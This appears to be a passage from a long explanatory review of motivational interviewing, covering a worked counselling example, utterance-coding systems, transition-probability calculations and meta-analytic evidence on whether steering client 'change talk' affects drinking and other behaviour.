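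| 3 | "My own father never turned up to anything. Still, I'm not an alcoholic. It was one bad night." | "That word doesn't fit you, and you don't want to be a father who doesn't turn up." | His father, placed last | "One bad night" |
| 4 | "No, I don't. And it isn't just one night, if I'm honest. The mornings are bad too." | "Tell me about the mornings." | His other reason for change | Nothing against change, since he offered nothing |
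| 5 | "I read the same email four times. My boss hasn't noticed yet. But by six I need to unwind." | "He hasn't noticed yet." | The worry in the word "yet" | His need to unwind |
| 6 | "It's a matter of time. I sleep badly, too. I thought a drink helped with that." | "Could I tell you something about that?" Martin nods. "Alcohol helps people fall asleep, then disturbs their sleep later in the night. What do you make of that?" | His mistaken belief about sleep | Every other fact about alcohol |
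| 7 | "So I drink because I'm tired, and I'm tired because I drink. I don't know if I could cut down, though." | "From 0 to 10, how confident are you that you could, if you decided to?" | His ability to change | The reasons for his doubt |
| 8 | "Four, maybe." | "Why a 4 and not a 1?" | The confidence he has | The confidence he lacks |
| 9 | "I did a whole January once. I saw my friends at football instead." | "You managed a month, and you found a way to keep your friends." | A past success | That he started again in February |
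| 10 | "I suppose I did. I could do weeknights, anyway." | "The bar is where you relax and see your friends. You also want your daughter to be able to count on you, the mornings are hard, and you've managed a month before. What have I left out?" | Both reasons for change, and his ability | His doubt about cutting down |

The counsellor never tells Martin to drink less and, apart from the fact about sleep, adds little that he did not say or imply. Yet after ten turns Martin has talked at length about his daughter and his mornings and has suggested a change himself. His friends were at first a reason to keep drinking, but by turn 9 they are part of the evidence that he could stop for a while.

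Relaxing has received less attention. Martin mentioned it in his opening remark and again in turn 5, but the counsellor acknowledged it only in half a sentence of the summary. This makes the conversation one-sided. It also leaves a practical problem, because if Martin does give up weeknights, he will still need a way to unwind at six o'clock, and the counsellor hasn't asked him what that might be.

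### The same skills in the other direction

Martin could say the same words to a counsellor who reflects the other half of them. The counsellor says, "The bar is where you get to relax." Martin agrees, and says that he spends all day on the phone and nobody at the bar wants anything from him. The counsellor asks what he would lose if he went less often. Martin says he would lose his friends, some of whom he has known since school. The counsellor says, "You're loyal to people," and Martin adds that they would think he was avoiding them.

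The counsellor then asks Martin how important it is to him to drink less. Martin says 4, and the counsellor asks why it is not a 10. "Because it was one play," Martin says. "I'll go to the next one." The counsellor sums up by saying that Martin missed a play and is slow in the mornings, and that he works hard, has good friends and has one place where he can relax.

This counsellor used a reflection, an open question, an affirmation, a ruler and a summary, just as the first one did. Each reply is accurate and sympathetic, and the double-sided summary includes both of Martin's reasons for change, although it puts them first. An observer who checked only for warmth and good listening would have trouble telling the two conversations apart. To distinguish them, the observer would also need to know the change goal and record which of Martin's remarks each counsellor took up.

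Moyers tells the hosts, Hinds and Kaplan, that when a client is ambivalent, change talk is a "golden thread" for the counsellor to pick up and pull, while leaving sustain talk alone. But she believes she could also lead a client who came in hoping to change to list all the reasons not to, give up and leave. Both hosts think they could do it too. Moyers remembers doing it by accident, which is perhaps the greater risk. A kind listener who asks a worried drinker what he enjoys about the bar, and keeps listening, may help him make the case for going back.

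### What goes wrong, and how the client's reply shows it

The client's next reply is the quickest check on whether what the counsellor said has worked. If the counsellor has started to argue, the client tends to begin with "Yes, but". Miller and Rollnick (2013) note in *Conversations about Change*, the opening chapter of their textbook's third edition, that clients sometimes leave out the "Yes". Rollnick and colleagues add two other signs, a blank look and a quiet nod, which are easier to miss because a nod looks like agreement.

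SAMHSA gives an example of an argument getting worse with Jerry, the client whose wife sent him. Jerry says he does not think he is an alcoholic. In the version that goes wrong, the counsellor proposes an assessment to find out whether he is. Jerry replies that he did not come for that and doubts counselling will help him. He is now objecting to the counsellor rather than to a label. In Lundahl and Burke's terms, his sustain talk has turned into discord, which more evidence about his drinking will not resolve.

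When a counsellor moves to planning too early, the client doubts that the change is possible. A counsellor who thinks the client is ready normally summarises the client's change talk and then asks a *key question*, such as "So what do you think you'll do?" If the client says that he intends to stop, planning can begin. If he says that quitting would be too hard right now, SAMHSA tells the counsellor to go back to evoking. It is a mistake to treat his answer as a practical problem and start solving it. The counsellor suggests a support group, the client says that he hates groups, and soon he has found something wrong with every suggestion.

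When a summary leaves out every objection, the client usually raises them again. If Martin's counsellor had mentioned only his daughter, his mornings and his successful January, Martin might have answered, "You make it sound easy, but I'd never see anyone." The counsellor would then hear the sustain talk anyway, and Martin would suspect that nobody had heard it the first time.

SAMHSA's advice on summarizing sustain talk is not entirely consistent. It says that a summary of the client's ambivalence should acknowledge the sustain talk while highlighting the change talk, but that the summary leading into planning should restate the change talk and keep reflections of sustain talk to a minimum. The closing summary in Jerry's conversation mentions his wife's concern, his poor memory and his wish to work out what to do. It omits his remarks that the problem is not really serious and that he is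 not an alcoholic. The counsellor then asks, "Did I miss anything?", so Jerry can put them back if he is willing to correct the counsellor and the counsellor waits for his answer.

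## How to measure steering, and whether what people say predicts what they do

According to *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, counsellors' ratings of their own skill at MI bear no relation to trained listeners' ratings, and only the listeners' ratings predict how clients do. Clinicians left one early workshop sure they had learned the method, but recordings showed that their practice had changed only modestly and that their clients talked much as before. Researchers therefore record sessions and code them. They designed the codes to check whether counsellors were doing MI properly, but the codes also show how hard a counsellor is steering and whether the client follows.

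### Labelling each utterance

The first coding system for MI, the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC), dates from 1997. In *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC)*, Miller, Moyers and colleagues (2008) define its basic unit, the utterance, as a complete thought. A counsellor who reflects that a client feels confident about quitting, then asks where the confidence comes from, has made two utterances, a reflection and a question. They recommend going through each recording three times, once for overall ratings, once for the counsellor's utterances and once for the client's.

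Researchers usually sort the counsellor's utterances into three groups. Open questions, reflections and affirmations are "MI-consistent". Warnings, orders, confrontation and unrequested advice are "MI-inconsistent". Everything else, including closed questions and plain information, is "other". They sort the client's utterances into change talk, sustain talk and neutral.

Some of the rules would surprise an outsider. *Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk* (Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) prints examples from version 2.0 of the code, including a client's remark that he ended up blacking out on Friday night, which is coded as sustain talk. Most people would take that as a reason to drink less. It presumably counts as sustain talk because the client is reporting an act of drinking. After version 2.0, CASAA, the research centre behind the code,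 dropped most talk about past behaviour in its *Revision for Client Language Coding* (2008).

Coders also agree more on some labels than others. When Apodaca and colleagues had a second coder check a fifth of their sessions, agreement was excellent for the amount of change talk (0.85, where 1 is perfect) but only fair for sustain talk (0.54).

### Rating the counsellor's effort to steer

Labelling every utterance takes a long time. A shorter system, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), looks only at the counsellor, usually in a random 20-minute stretch of the session. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, have coders write down the change goal before they start. The coder counts certain acts and also gives four overall ratings from 1 to 5, for partnership, empathy, "cultivating change talk" and "softening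 sustain talk". The last two come close to a direct measure of steering:

| Score | Cultivating change talk | Softening sustain talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows no particular interest in the client's reasons for change | Keeps responding in ways that bring out more arguments against change |
| 3 | Often takes up change talk, but misses some chances to encourage it | Mostly favours sustain talk, but sometimes moves away from it |
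| 5 | Works consistently to make change talk deeper, stronger or more frequent | Works consistently to make sustain talk shallower, weaker or less frequent |

These ratings would distinguish Martin's two counsellors from the previous section, who sounded equally warm. The one who drew out his reasons for drinking less would score 4 or 5 on both scales. The one who drew out his loyalty to his friends at the bar would score about 1 on softening sustain talk, because the manual gives low scores for evoking sustain talk, even through good open questions and reflections. Both counsellors could still score well on empathy.

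The counsellor's "technical" score is the average of the two steering ratings, and the "relational" score is the average of partnership and empathy. A low technical score is a fault only if the counsellor meant to steer. Moyers and colleagues note that a session low on cultivating change talk may still be highly empathic and clinically appropriate, and one example they give of a 3 is a counsellor paying equal attention to both sides.

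The MITI rates a counsellor's effort, and its manual tells coders not to penalise a counsellor whose client offers no change talk. Finding out whether the steering worked therefore requires coding the client too. *What's wrong with motivational interviewing?* (Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller, 2025) points out that no one knows what score a counsellor needs in order to help clients. It also cites a review of health care trials in which the studies that checked the quality of the MI found smaller effects than the studies that did not. The codes may miss something that good counsellors do.

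### Two calculations

Suppose that in a long session the counsellor speaks 200 times and Martin answers each time with one utterance. The counts below are invented.

| What the counsellor did | Change talk came next | Sustain talk came next | Neutral talk came next | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about reasons to drink less | 24 | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| Asked about reasons to carry on | 3 | 21 | 6 | 30 |
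| Anything else | 33 | 15 | 82 | 130 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 | 200 |

*Proportion change talk* is the share of the client's speech about the change that favours it. With CT for the number of change talk utterances and ST for the number of sustain talk utterances:

CT / (CT + ST) = 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.60

The proportion excludes neutral talk and, unlike a simple count, does not rise just because the session is longer. But it doesn't show how much the client said, since three utterances for change and two against would also give 0.60.

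A *transition probability* is the proportion of times that a client immediately follows a given kind of counsellor act with a given kind of utterance. Martin answered 24 of the 40 questions about drinking less with change talk, a probability of 24/40 = 0.60. To interpret that number, we need to compare it with his overall rate of change talk, which was 60 of 200 replies, or 0.30. If the questions had made no difference, he would have answered about 12 of the 40 with change talk.

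Researchers often report an odds ratio as well. The odds of change talk were 24 to 16, or 1.5, after a question about drinking less, and 36 to 124, or 0.29, after everything else the counsellor did. Dividing 1.5 by 0.29 gives an odds ratio of about 5.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the questions made no difference.

The counts also show how much a counsellor's choice of questions can affect the proportion. If the counsellor had spent all 70 questions on reasons to drink less, and Martin had kept answering at the same rates, he would have produced 75 utterances of change talk and 22 of sustain talk, a proportion of 0.77. With all 70 questions on reasons to carry on, he would have produced 40 and 64, a proportion of 0.38. Someone who saw only the proportions might think they came from two clients with quite different levels of motivation.

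### Why talking might lead to doing

Miller and Rose set out a causal chain in their 2009 article. In it, training improves a counsellor's skills and empathy, which lead clients to resist less and to voice more preparatory change talk, such as desires and reasons to change. That talk leads to commitment, which leads to changed behaviour.

The chain contains two hypotheses. The *technical hypothesis* is that MI works because the counsellor's skills raise change talk and lower sustain talk, and this shift leads to behaviour change. The *relational hypothesis* is that MI works through empathy and the quality of the relationship. Miller and Rose think both could be true.

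The technical hypothesis has to explain why talking about a change would make a person more likely to carry it out. Cognitive dissonance is one candidate, but it does not guarantee the change the counsellor wants. If Martin says he wants his daughter to be able to count on him and then goes to the bar, he can relieve the conflict by drinking less, or by deciding that one school play doesn't matter much.

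Bem's self-perception theory does not depend on any such conflict. If Martin is unsure what he wants and hears himself give four reasons for cutting down, he may conclude that he wants to cut down.

People also like to be consistent with what they've told someone else, especially when they were specific. Miller and Rose connect commitment talk with research on "implementation intentions", which are plans for when and how to act. For example, "I'll stay in on weeknights" is easier to keep to and harder to evade than "I should drink less".

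On all three accounts, Martin has to regard the words as his own. If he praises sobriety because a judge has asked for a report on him, he already has an explanation for what he said and doesn't need to infer anything about his wishes.

### Can counsellors change what clients say?

In 1993, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan compared two counselling styles with problem drinkers who came for a "check-up", a session of feedback on their drinking. They randomly assigned each drinker to a style, and the same counsellors delivered both. One style was to persuade the drinker and confront any resistance, and the other was MI. Drinkers in the MI group voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance.

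The drinkers were randomly assigned to a counselling style, so their earlier motivation is unlikely to explain the difference. But confrontation and MI differ in warmth as well as in which remarks the counsellor encourages, so this experiment could not show that steering caused the difference.

In 1985 Patterson and Forgatch found that clients' resistance rose and fell in steps as clinicians switched between directing and reflecting within a session. Glynn and Moyers (2010) used the same kind of switching to study change talk. In 2017 Theresa Moyers and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which some counsellors learned to attend to client language in addition to the relational skills of MI. Forsberg and colleagues cite the 2010 and 2017 studies as evidence that counsellors influence the balance of change talk and sustain talk. The 2017 trial is particularly relevant to steering because the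 extra training concerned client language rather than listening in general.

Sequential studies examine what the client says immediately after the therapist speaks. Coders must keep the utterances in order, and Martin, Moyers and colleagues adapted the MISC for that purpose in *Motivational Interviewing Sequential Code for Observing Process Exchanges (MI-SCOPE) Coder's Manual*. In 38 sessions from Project MATCH, a large American trial of alcohol treatments, Moyers and Martin (2006) found that change talk tended to follow MI-consistent utterances and sustain talk tended to follow MI-inconsistent ones.

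Apodaca and colleagues then asked which particular acts were responsible. They coded 29,673 utterances from single sessions with 92 college students whose university had sent them to talk about their drinking. Across all the replies they analysed, about 30% were change talk and 12% were sustain talk. The figures for each act were:

| Counsellor's act | Change talk came next | Sustain talk came next |
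|---|---|---|
| Open question | 41% | 20% |
| Affirmation | 40% | 5% |
| Complex reflection | 37% | 16% |
| Simple reflection | 37% | 16% |
| Closed question | 23% | 7% |
| Giving information | 15% | 6% |

Open questions and reflections raised both change talk and sustain talk. The odds ratio for open questions was a little higher for sustain talk (2.09) than for change talk (1.76). So the core skills of MI seem to get people talking about their drinking without pushing them either way.

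That conclusion would be premature, because version 2.0 of the MISC did not record whether a question invited talk for or against change. "What do you like about drinking?" and "What worries you about it?" both counted as open questions, and the sessions included an exercise on pros and cons, so the counsellors asked many of both kinds. Apodaca and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite a 2014 study by Barnett and colleagues in which reflecting either change talk or sustain talk drew more of the same kind.

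Studies that do record the direction find large differences. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* covers 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia, where the change goal was taking their medication. When the counsellor asked about not taking it, 58% of the replies were sustain talk and 8% were change talk. Questions that covered both sides drew more change talk (36%) than sustain talk (19%).

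*The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, a recent study of people in treatment for substance use, found similar results. Questions and reflections about changing drew change talk, and those about not changing drew sustain talk. The remaining MI-consistent acts made no difference; change talk followed them 44 times, compared with the 43 expected by chance.

Affirmation looked like the exception in Apodaca's study, since it was followed by more change talk and less sustain talk. The evidence is thin, because only 144 of the students' replies followed an affirmation, and 8 of those were sustain talk when about 18 would have been expected. Among the schizophrenia patients, nine out of ten replies to acts such as affirming and emphasising the patient's control were neutral.

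Across studies, then, what a counsellor asks about seems to matter more than whether the question is open or the reflection complex. This also helps to explain the results of *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018), which pooled 36 studies with 3,025 participants. Counsellors who used more MI-consistent skills heard more change talk (a correlation of 0.55) but also more sustain talk (0.40), partly because everyone says more in a longer session. When Magill and colleagues used proportions, which avoid that problem, the correlation between MI-consistent skill and the proportion of change talk was only 0.11.

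The correlation of r = 0.11 is small, but it probably understates what steering can do. It measures skill as the share of utterances that are MI-consistent, which includes open questions about the pleasures of drinking. The counsellors were also much alike, since most had been trained and supervised for a trial. In Apodaca's sessions, only 69 of the nearly 30,000 utterances were MI-inconsistent.

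### Does what clients say predict what they do?

Miller's early results did not support his emphasis on change talk. In the 1993 experiment, clients who resisted more during the session drank more 6, 12 and 24 months later, but the amount of change talk did not predict how much they drank. His team then coded the first 20 minutes of the sessions from a later trial with drug users and again found no relation between change talk and outcome.

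Amrhein spent three years on the recordings from that second trial, in which some clients' commitment fell sharply as the planning began. He rated the strength of each statement instead of counting statements, and he separated commitment from desire, ability, reasons and need. Only the strength of commitment directly predicted drug use, while the other kinds of talk predicted commitment. The clients who did well were those whose commitment grew during the session. What clients said near the end was the best predictor, and how committed they sounded at the start made no difference.

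Miller and Rose conclude that the team had been measuring the wrong thing at the wrong time. They may be right, but Amrhein's analysis covered 84 clients and tested several kinds of speech at several points in the session, after a simpler measure had failed. An analysis like that can produce a pattern by chance, so it matters whether other researchers find the same one.

In some studies, statements of commitment to change predicted outcomes, both among problem gamblers a year later and among cocaine users in cognitive-behavioural therapy. Other studies have not found this link. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, a review, describes a study by Baer and colleagues of 54 sessions with homeless adolescents, in which statements of commitment were unrelated to later substance use. Statements that they did not want to change, or could not, came up less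 than once every five minutes but strongly predicted less abstinence up to three months later.

Meta-analyses have found results similar to those of Baer's study. Magill's 2014 meta-analysis of 12 studies found no reliable relation between change talk and outcome (r = 0.06), but more sustain talk was associated with worse outcomes (r = −0.24, where higher outcome scores are better).

The larger 2018 analysis scored outcomes the other way round, as the amount of drinking or other risky behaviour at follow-up, so a negative correlation there is good news:

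| What the researchers measured in the session | Correlation with later risk behaviour |
|---|---|
| Amount of change talk | −0.01 |
| Amount of sustain talk | 0.19 |
| Proportion change talk | −0.16 |
| Counsellor's empathy | −0.04 |
| Counsellor's MI spirit | −0.04 |

The figures for change talk, empathy and spirit are too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The other two are reliable but small. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the differences in behaviour between clients.

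One review was more positive about change talk. *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing* (2014), a review of 37 studies by Romano and Peters, concluded that client language in favour of change was consistently related to good outcomes. But it relied on the results researchers had chosen to report. The estimate from Magill and colleagues is the better guide because the team asked the original researchers for their data and got it for 34 of the 36 samples, including unpublished results.

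In *Do what you say and say what you are going to do*, Magill, Bernstein and colleagues (2018) looked for Amrhein's pattern in 13 studies of addictive behaviour with 1,556 participants. The number of commitment statements did not predict outcomes, whether clients committed to changing or to carrying on. Sustain talk about reasons, desire and ability did predict more drinking, drug use or gambling.

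These were counts, but Amrhein had found that strength was what mattered. Few researchers rate strength, partly because coders have trouble agreeing on it, which is also why CASAA made those ratings optional. So the best-known evidence that change talk matters rests on a measure that few later studies have used.

Sustain talk (what people say against changing) predicts outcomes better than change talk (what they say in favour of it), even though coders agree less about sustain talk, which should weaken its correlations. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* includes a counselling trial with harmful drinkers in Goa, India, where drinking outcomes again depended on less sustain talk, not on more change talk.

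This may be because MI counsellors ask every client for change talk, and most clients can produce some. Sustain talk comes up even though counsellors try not to encourage it, so it may reveal more about the client. If so, counsellors would be mistaken to judge a session by how much change talk they collected.

The relational hypothesis has the weakest support in these figures, which is surprising because MI began with Miller's finding that counsellors' empathy predicted clients' drinking. Nearly all the counsellors in the pooled studies were empathic, averaging 4.3 out of 5, and a study cannot show that empathy matters when its counsellors barely differ in it. Magill and colleagues recommend testing the hypothesis again in ordinary clinics, where counsellors vary more.

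### How large an effect the chain implies

If skill affects behaviour by way of what clients say, a rough estimate of that indirect effect is the product of the two 2018 correlations:

0.11 × (−0.16) = −0.0176

On this estimate, clients of a counsellor whose skill is one standard deviation above average would later show about 0.018 standard deviations less risk behaviour because of what they said in the session. If clients' drinking days per month had a standard deviation of 8 (an invented figure), the difference would be 0.14 of a day per month, or about one fewer drinking day every seven months.

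Multiplying the correlations in this way assumes several things:

- Both relations are causal and roughly linear.
- The relation between speech and behaviour would be the same if all the counsellors were equally skilled.
- Both figures apply to the same kinds of clients and counsellors, although they come from partly different sets of studies.
- The codes measure skill and speech accurately.

The first assumption is the most doubtful, and if it fails, the true effect could be zero. The true effect could also be larger than estimated, because coding errors usually make correlations look smaller than they are. Multiplying the ends of the published 95% confidence intervals nearest to zero gives −0.003, and multiplying the ends farthest from zero gives about −0.04. This range is rough, but all the values in it are small.

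A better measure of steering would give a larger estimate. If directed questions and reflections had a correlation of 0.5 with proportion change talk, the product would be −0.08. But it is much harder to change how people act than how they talk. Even a counsellor who completely controlled the balance of a client's speech could not push the product beyond −0.16, the correlation between speech and behaviour.

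None of this measures the total effect of MI, which could also work in ways that do not show up in the client's words. Magill and colleagues also conclude that more must be happening in sessions than the theory specifies.

### Does the talk cause the change or only reveal it?

Miller and Rose doubt that saying the words causes change, since nobody expects a person to change by chanting "I will change" a hundred times. They suggest that a private event, such as a decision, may produce both the commitment talk and the later change. They compare the talk to an engagement ring, which announces a couple's engagement but doesn't cause it. On this view, MI can still help by prompting the decision.

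A more sceptical view is that the client was already motivated on arrival and the session only revealed that motivation. In that case, change talk would predict behaviour without causing it, and drawing out more change talk would achieve nothing.

Some evidence counts against this. Moyers and colleagues (2007) found that change talk and sustain talk each predicted drinking even after controlling for clients' drinking and readiness to change before treatment. In Amrhein's data, clients who did well and clients who did badly had started with similar drug use and motivation scores. Many of those who later stayed off drugs began the session strongly committed to using them and ended it strongly committed to stopping.

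These findings make the sceptical view less likely but do not rule it out. Questionnaires measure motivation crudely, and a client who had half decided to stop might take most of an hour to admit it. Amrhein also found that clients who later lied about being abstinent had shown the same wavering commitment in the session as clients who admitted to using drugs. They presumably revealed this without meaning to, which is easier to explain if speech is a sign of motivation than if it is a cause.

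The experiments on counsellors show that counsellors can change what clients say, so client speech is not just a readout of fixed motivation. But the change in speech might still have no effect on behaviour, and if a counsellor can get change talk from almost anyone by asking for it, change talk becomes a less reliable sign of motivation.

*Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* points out that change talk in Amrhein's categories can also come from pressure. A smoker who says "I need to stop" may want to be healthy, or may feel guilty about not looking after himself. The statement would rate as strong on Amrhein's scale in both cases, although it expresses a willing choice only in the first. If self-perception theory is right, a pressured statement should also persuade the speaker less.

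To find out whether evoked change talk causes change, researchers would have to randomly assign clients to counselling with or without it, keep empathy the same, and measure both what clients say and what they do. The closest to this is a trial that compares MI with spirit-only MI, in which the counsellor listens just as carefully but is not allowed to evoke change talk.

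## Whether people change more, and whether steering adds anything

A trial of MI compares people who got MI with people who didn't, so the result depends heavily on what the second group got instead. If that group got nothing, any difference includes the effects of an hour of someone's attention, questions about drinking, and whatever facts the counsellor passed on. Most of these effects cancel out if the second group got another treatment of the same length. MI usually beats no treatment by a small margin that shrinks over the following months, but it rarely beats another treatment.

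### Drinking and drug use

Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (Schwenker and colleagues, December 2023) pooled 93 randomised trials with 22,776 participants. Seventy-two of the trials took place in the US. Clients had between one and nine sessions, most often one, and sessions lasted from 10 minutes to almost two and a half hours.

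The table gives each result as a standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Dividing by the spread lets reviewers combine a trial that counted drinks with one that counted days of drug use. Positive figures favour MI, and bold figures have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. The words in brackets are the reviewers' ratings of how certain the evidence is, from very low to high.

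| MI compared with | Just after treatment | Short-term follow-up | Medium-term follow-up | Long-term follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | **0.48** (low) | **0.20** (very low) | **0.12** (low) | 0.12 (very low) |
| Usual treatment | **−0.14** (very low) | 0.07 (low) | **0.12** (low) | 0.06 (low) |
| Assessment and feedback | not measured | 0.09 (low) | **0.24** (moderate) | **0.24** (moderate) |
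| Another active treatment | 0.07 (low) | 0.05 (low) | 0.08 (low) | 0.03 (low) |

To see what 0.48 means, suppose we pick one person at random from those who had MI and one from those who had nothing. The gap between two people's scores has a spread √2 times that of a single score. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the chance that the person who had MI is doing better is

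Φ(0.48 / √2) = Φ(0.34) ≈ 0.63

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If MI had no effect, the chance would be 50%. So it is 63% just after treatment, 56% at short-term follow-up and 53% at medium-term follow-up. Even the 63% comes from only six trials with 471 people, and the two ends of its confidence interval correspond to 52% and 74%.

MI did hardly better than usual treatment, and slightly worse just after treatment, even though usual treatment was often quite modest. Typically someone told the clients their screening results, advised them to stop and gave them something to read. MI, by contrast, needs a trained counsellor and usually about an hour per session.

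At longer follow-up, MI does best when compared with assessment and feedback, where clients got reading material and could ask questions but had no counselling. The SMD for that comparison rises from 0.09 to 0.24 at long-term follow-up. I would not conclude that the benefit grows with time, since the two figures come from different sets of trials and the long-term one rests on three trials with 448 people.

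MI aims to increase motivation, but the reviewers could not show that it made people readier to change. The SMD for readiness was 0.05 compared with no intervention and 0.15 compared with other active treatments, where the confidence interval just reached zero. The reviewers rated 69 of the 93 trials at high risk of bias in at least one respect, and they expect future studies to change their conclusions.

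Clients can also respond in opposite ways without the average showing it. Project MATCH, the large American trial of alcohol treatments, compared a form of MI with cognitive-behavioural therapy and with a therapy based on the twelve steps of Alcoholics Anonymous. *Matching alcoholism treatments to client heterogeneity* reports that after three years, among the angriest third of clients, those who had MI were abstinent on 76% of days, compared with 66% for the other two treatments. The researchers had predicted this, presumably because a counsellor who does not argue gives an angry client less to resist. Clients low in anger did better in the other treatments.

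### Exercise, gambling and other behaviour

Results for exercise look better at first. *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes* (Zhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) pooled 97 trials with 27,811 adults. Programmes that included MI increased total physical activity by 0.45 standard deviations. The standard deviation of daily steps between people is typically 2,940, so this amounts to about 1,323 extra steps a day. People also did about 95 more minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a week and sat for 51 fewer minutes a day.

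But MI was only part of many of these programmes, which offered between one and 70 sessions of it. Zhu and colleagues found no evidence of a difference when the comparison group had an equally intensive programme without MI, and no evidence of a benefit beyond one year. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for total activity and very low for the rest.

Trials in physiotherapy show the same pattern. A 2025 meta-analysis of nine trials by Wintle and colleagues found that MI from a physiotherapist probably increased physical activity slightly compared with minimal treatment (SMD 0.21). When physiotherapists added MI to rehabilitation, patients were no more active than with rehabilitation alone (SMD 0.02). Miller lists the review in his running bibliography, *Systematic and Meta-Analyses of Research on Motivational Interviewing* (2026).

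There is little sign that MI affects gambling. *Motivational-interviewing-informed interventions for problem gambling and gambling disorder* (2025) pooled seven trials with 796 people. After treatment, the differences in gambling frequency, spending and symptom severity were all within 0.04 of zero. The reviewers concluded that earlier meta-analyses had overestimated what MI itself contributes.

*Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change* (Frost, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 104 earlier reviews from across the field, which contained 155 pooled comparisons of MI with something else. In 128 of these comparisons, the evidence was of low or very low quality. In 11, moderate-quality evidence showed a small benefit for drinking, drug use and physical activity, mostly lasting less than six months. The evidence that MI works for other behaviours is weaker.

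### Why the early figures were higher

MI's reputation comes partly from larger estimates than these. In 2005 Hettema, Steele and Miller pooled 72 trials and found an average short-term effect of 0.77. By the calculation above, that gives a treated person a 71% chance of doing better than someone in the comparison group. At follow-ups of up to a year, the effect had fallen to 0.30. In 2010 Lundahl and colleagues pooled 119 trials and found an average effect of 0.28 against weak comparisons, such as a waiting list, and 0.09 against specific treatments.

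In the 2005 review, the effect fell from 0.77 in the short term to 0.30 in the months after treatment, which is close to Lundahl's 0.28. Much of the apparent decline from 0.77 to 0.28, which people sometimes quote as evidence that the effect collapsed, had therefore already happened within the first review. More importantly, reviewers have since separated weak comparisons from strong ones.

Some results have also been disappointing, particularly with students. In 2015 Huh and colleagues analyzed individual data from 22 studies of college drinkers instead of relying on published averages. The estimated effects on drinks per week, peak drinking and alcohol problems were all very small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They did find a small reduction in alcohol problems when they looked separately at students who had individual MI with personal feedback.

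MI can still be worthwhile when it only matches another treatment, provided it takes less time. Burke and colleagues found in a 2004 review that methods adapted from MI did as well as cognitive-behavioural skills training and took less time. A clinic with a waiting list might reasonably choose MI for that reason alone.

### Did the clients get MI?

Miller warns in his bibliography that many trials of MI documented fidelity (how closely counsellors delivered the treatment as intended) poorly or not at all, and that the treatments they tested varied widely in content and quality. Some of the weak results may therefore come from treatments that weren't MI.

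The complaint has plenty of support. None of the seven gambling trials met the criteria that Miller and Rollnick proposed in 2014 for showing that clients had received MI. Zhu and colleagues planned to repeat their analysis without the low-fidelity trials, but couldn't because too few trials reported fidelity in a usable way. Cochrane's reviewers want future reviews to include only trials with evidence that the counsellors did MI.

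It is unclear whether better fidelity would have produced better results. In 2023 Beck and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of behaviour change counselling, an adaptation of MI for brief health consultations. Studies that followed recommendations for ensuring fidelity did not have significantly larger effects in the short or long term.

That does not settle the dispute, because researchers can follow every recommendation about training and monitoring and still employ mediocre counsellors, and Beck and colleagues themselves ask for more evidence. But if defenders of MI discount unsuccessful trials for poorly documenting what clients received, they must also discount many of the trials that favoured MI, which had the same fault.

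A more convincing defence would be a trial in which researchers recorded the sessions, confirmed that the counsellors were doing MI well, and found a clear advantage over equally good counselling of another kind.

### Taking the steering out

More change talk does not necessarily mean less drinking. *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, 1993) compared MI with confrontation and found that MI drew more change talk, but that drinking did not differ overall between the two styles. Clients cut their drinking by 57% within six weeks and were still drinking less a year later. The study had only 42 drinkers, including a group on a waiting list, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. The more a therapist confronted a client, the more that client drank a year later (r = 0.65), although difficult clients may also provoke more confrontation.

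The best evidence for steering comes from a clinic in Christchurch, New Zealand. *A randomized controlled trial of motivational enhancement therapy (MET)* (Sellman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2001) studied patients there with mild to moderate alcohol dependence. MET is a version of MI that follows a set manual and usually includes feedback on the client's drinking. Every patient first had a session of feedback and education. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four sessions of MET, four sessions of non-directive reflective listening, or no further counselling.

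Six months after treatment ended, an interviewer asked the patients about their drinking without knowing which treatment each had received. The researchers counted patients as heavy drinkers if they had drunk ten or more standard drinks on at least six occasions since treatment. Heavy drinkers made up 42.9% of the MET group, 62.5% of the listening group and 65.0% of those who had no further counselling (p = 0.04), so listening alone made little difference.

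Those percentages correspond to 18 of 42 patients after MET and 25 of 40 after listening. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 percentage points in favour of listening to 41 in favour of MET. Both groups scored about the same on general functioning. MET also involves planning and a good deal of structure, so the listening group may have lacked more than steering.

Jon Morgenstern's team in New York tried to isolate the effect of steering more carefully. Their first trial, reported in *A Pilot Test of Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change* (Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues, 2012), recruited 89 problem drinkers who wanted help to cut down. The team randomly assigned them to MI, to *spirit-only MI*, or to trying to change on their own. Both counselled groups had four one-hour sessions over eight weeks.

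According to the trial's registry entry, as reproduced by Syfrah (2008), spirit-only counsellors could show warmth, ask open questions, offer simple reflections and remind clients that change was their own responsibility. They had to reflect the client's whole experience, and could not aim at a particular behaviour, try to elicit change talk, or use double-sided or amplified reflections. With Martin, the drinker from the earlier examples, a spirit-only counsellor could have reflected his regret about the school play, but would have given his evenings at the bar the same attention.

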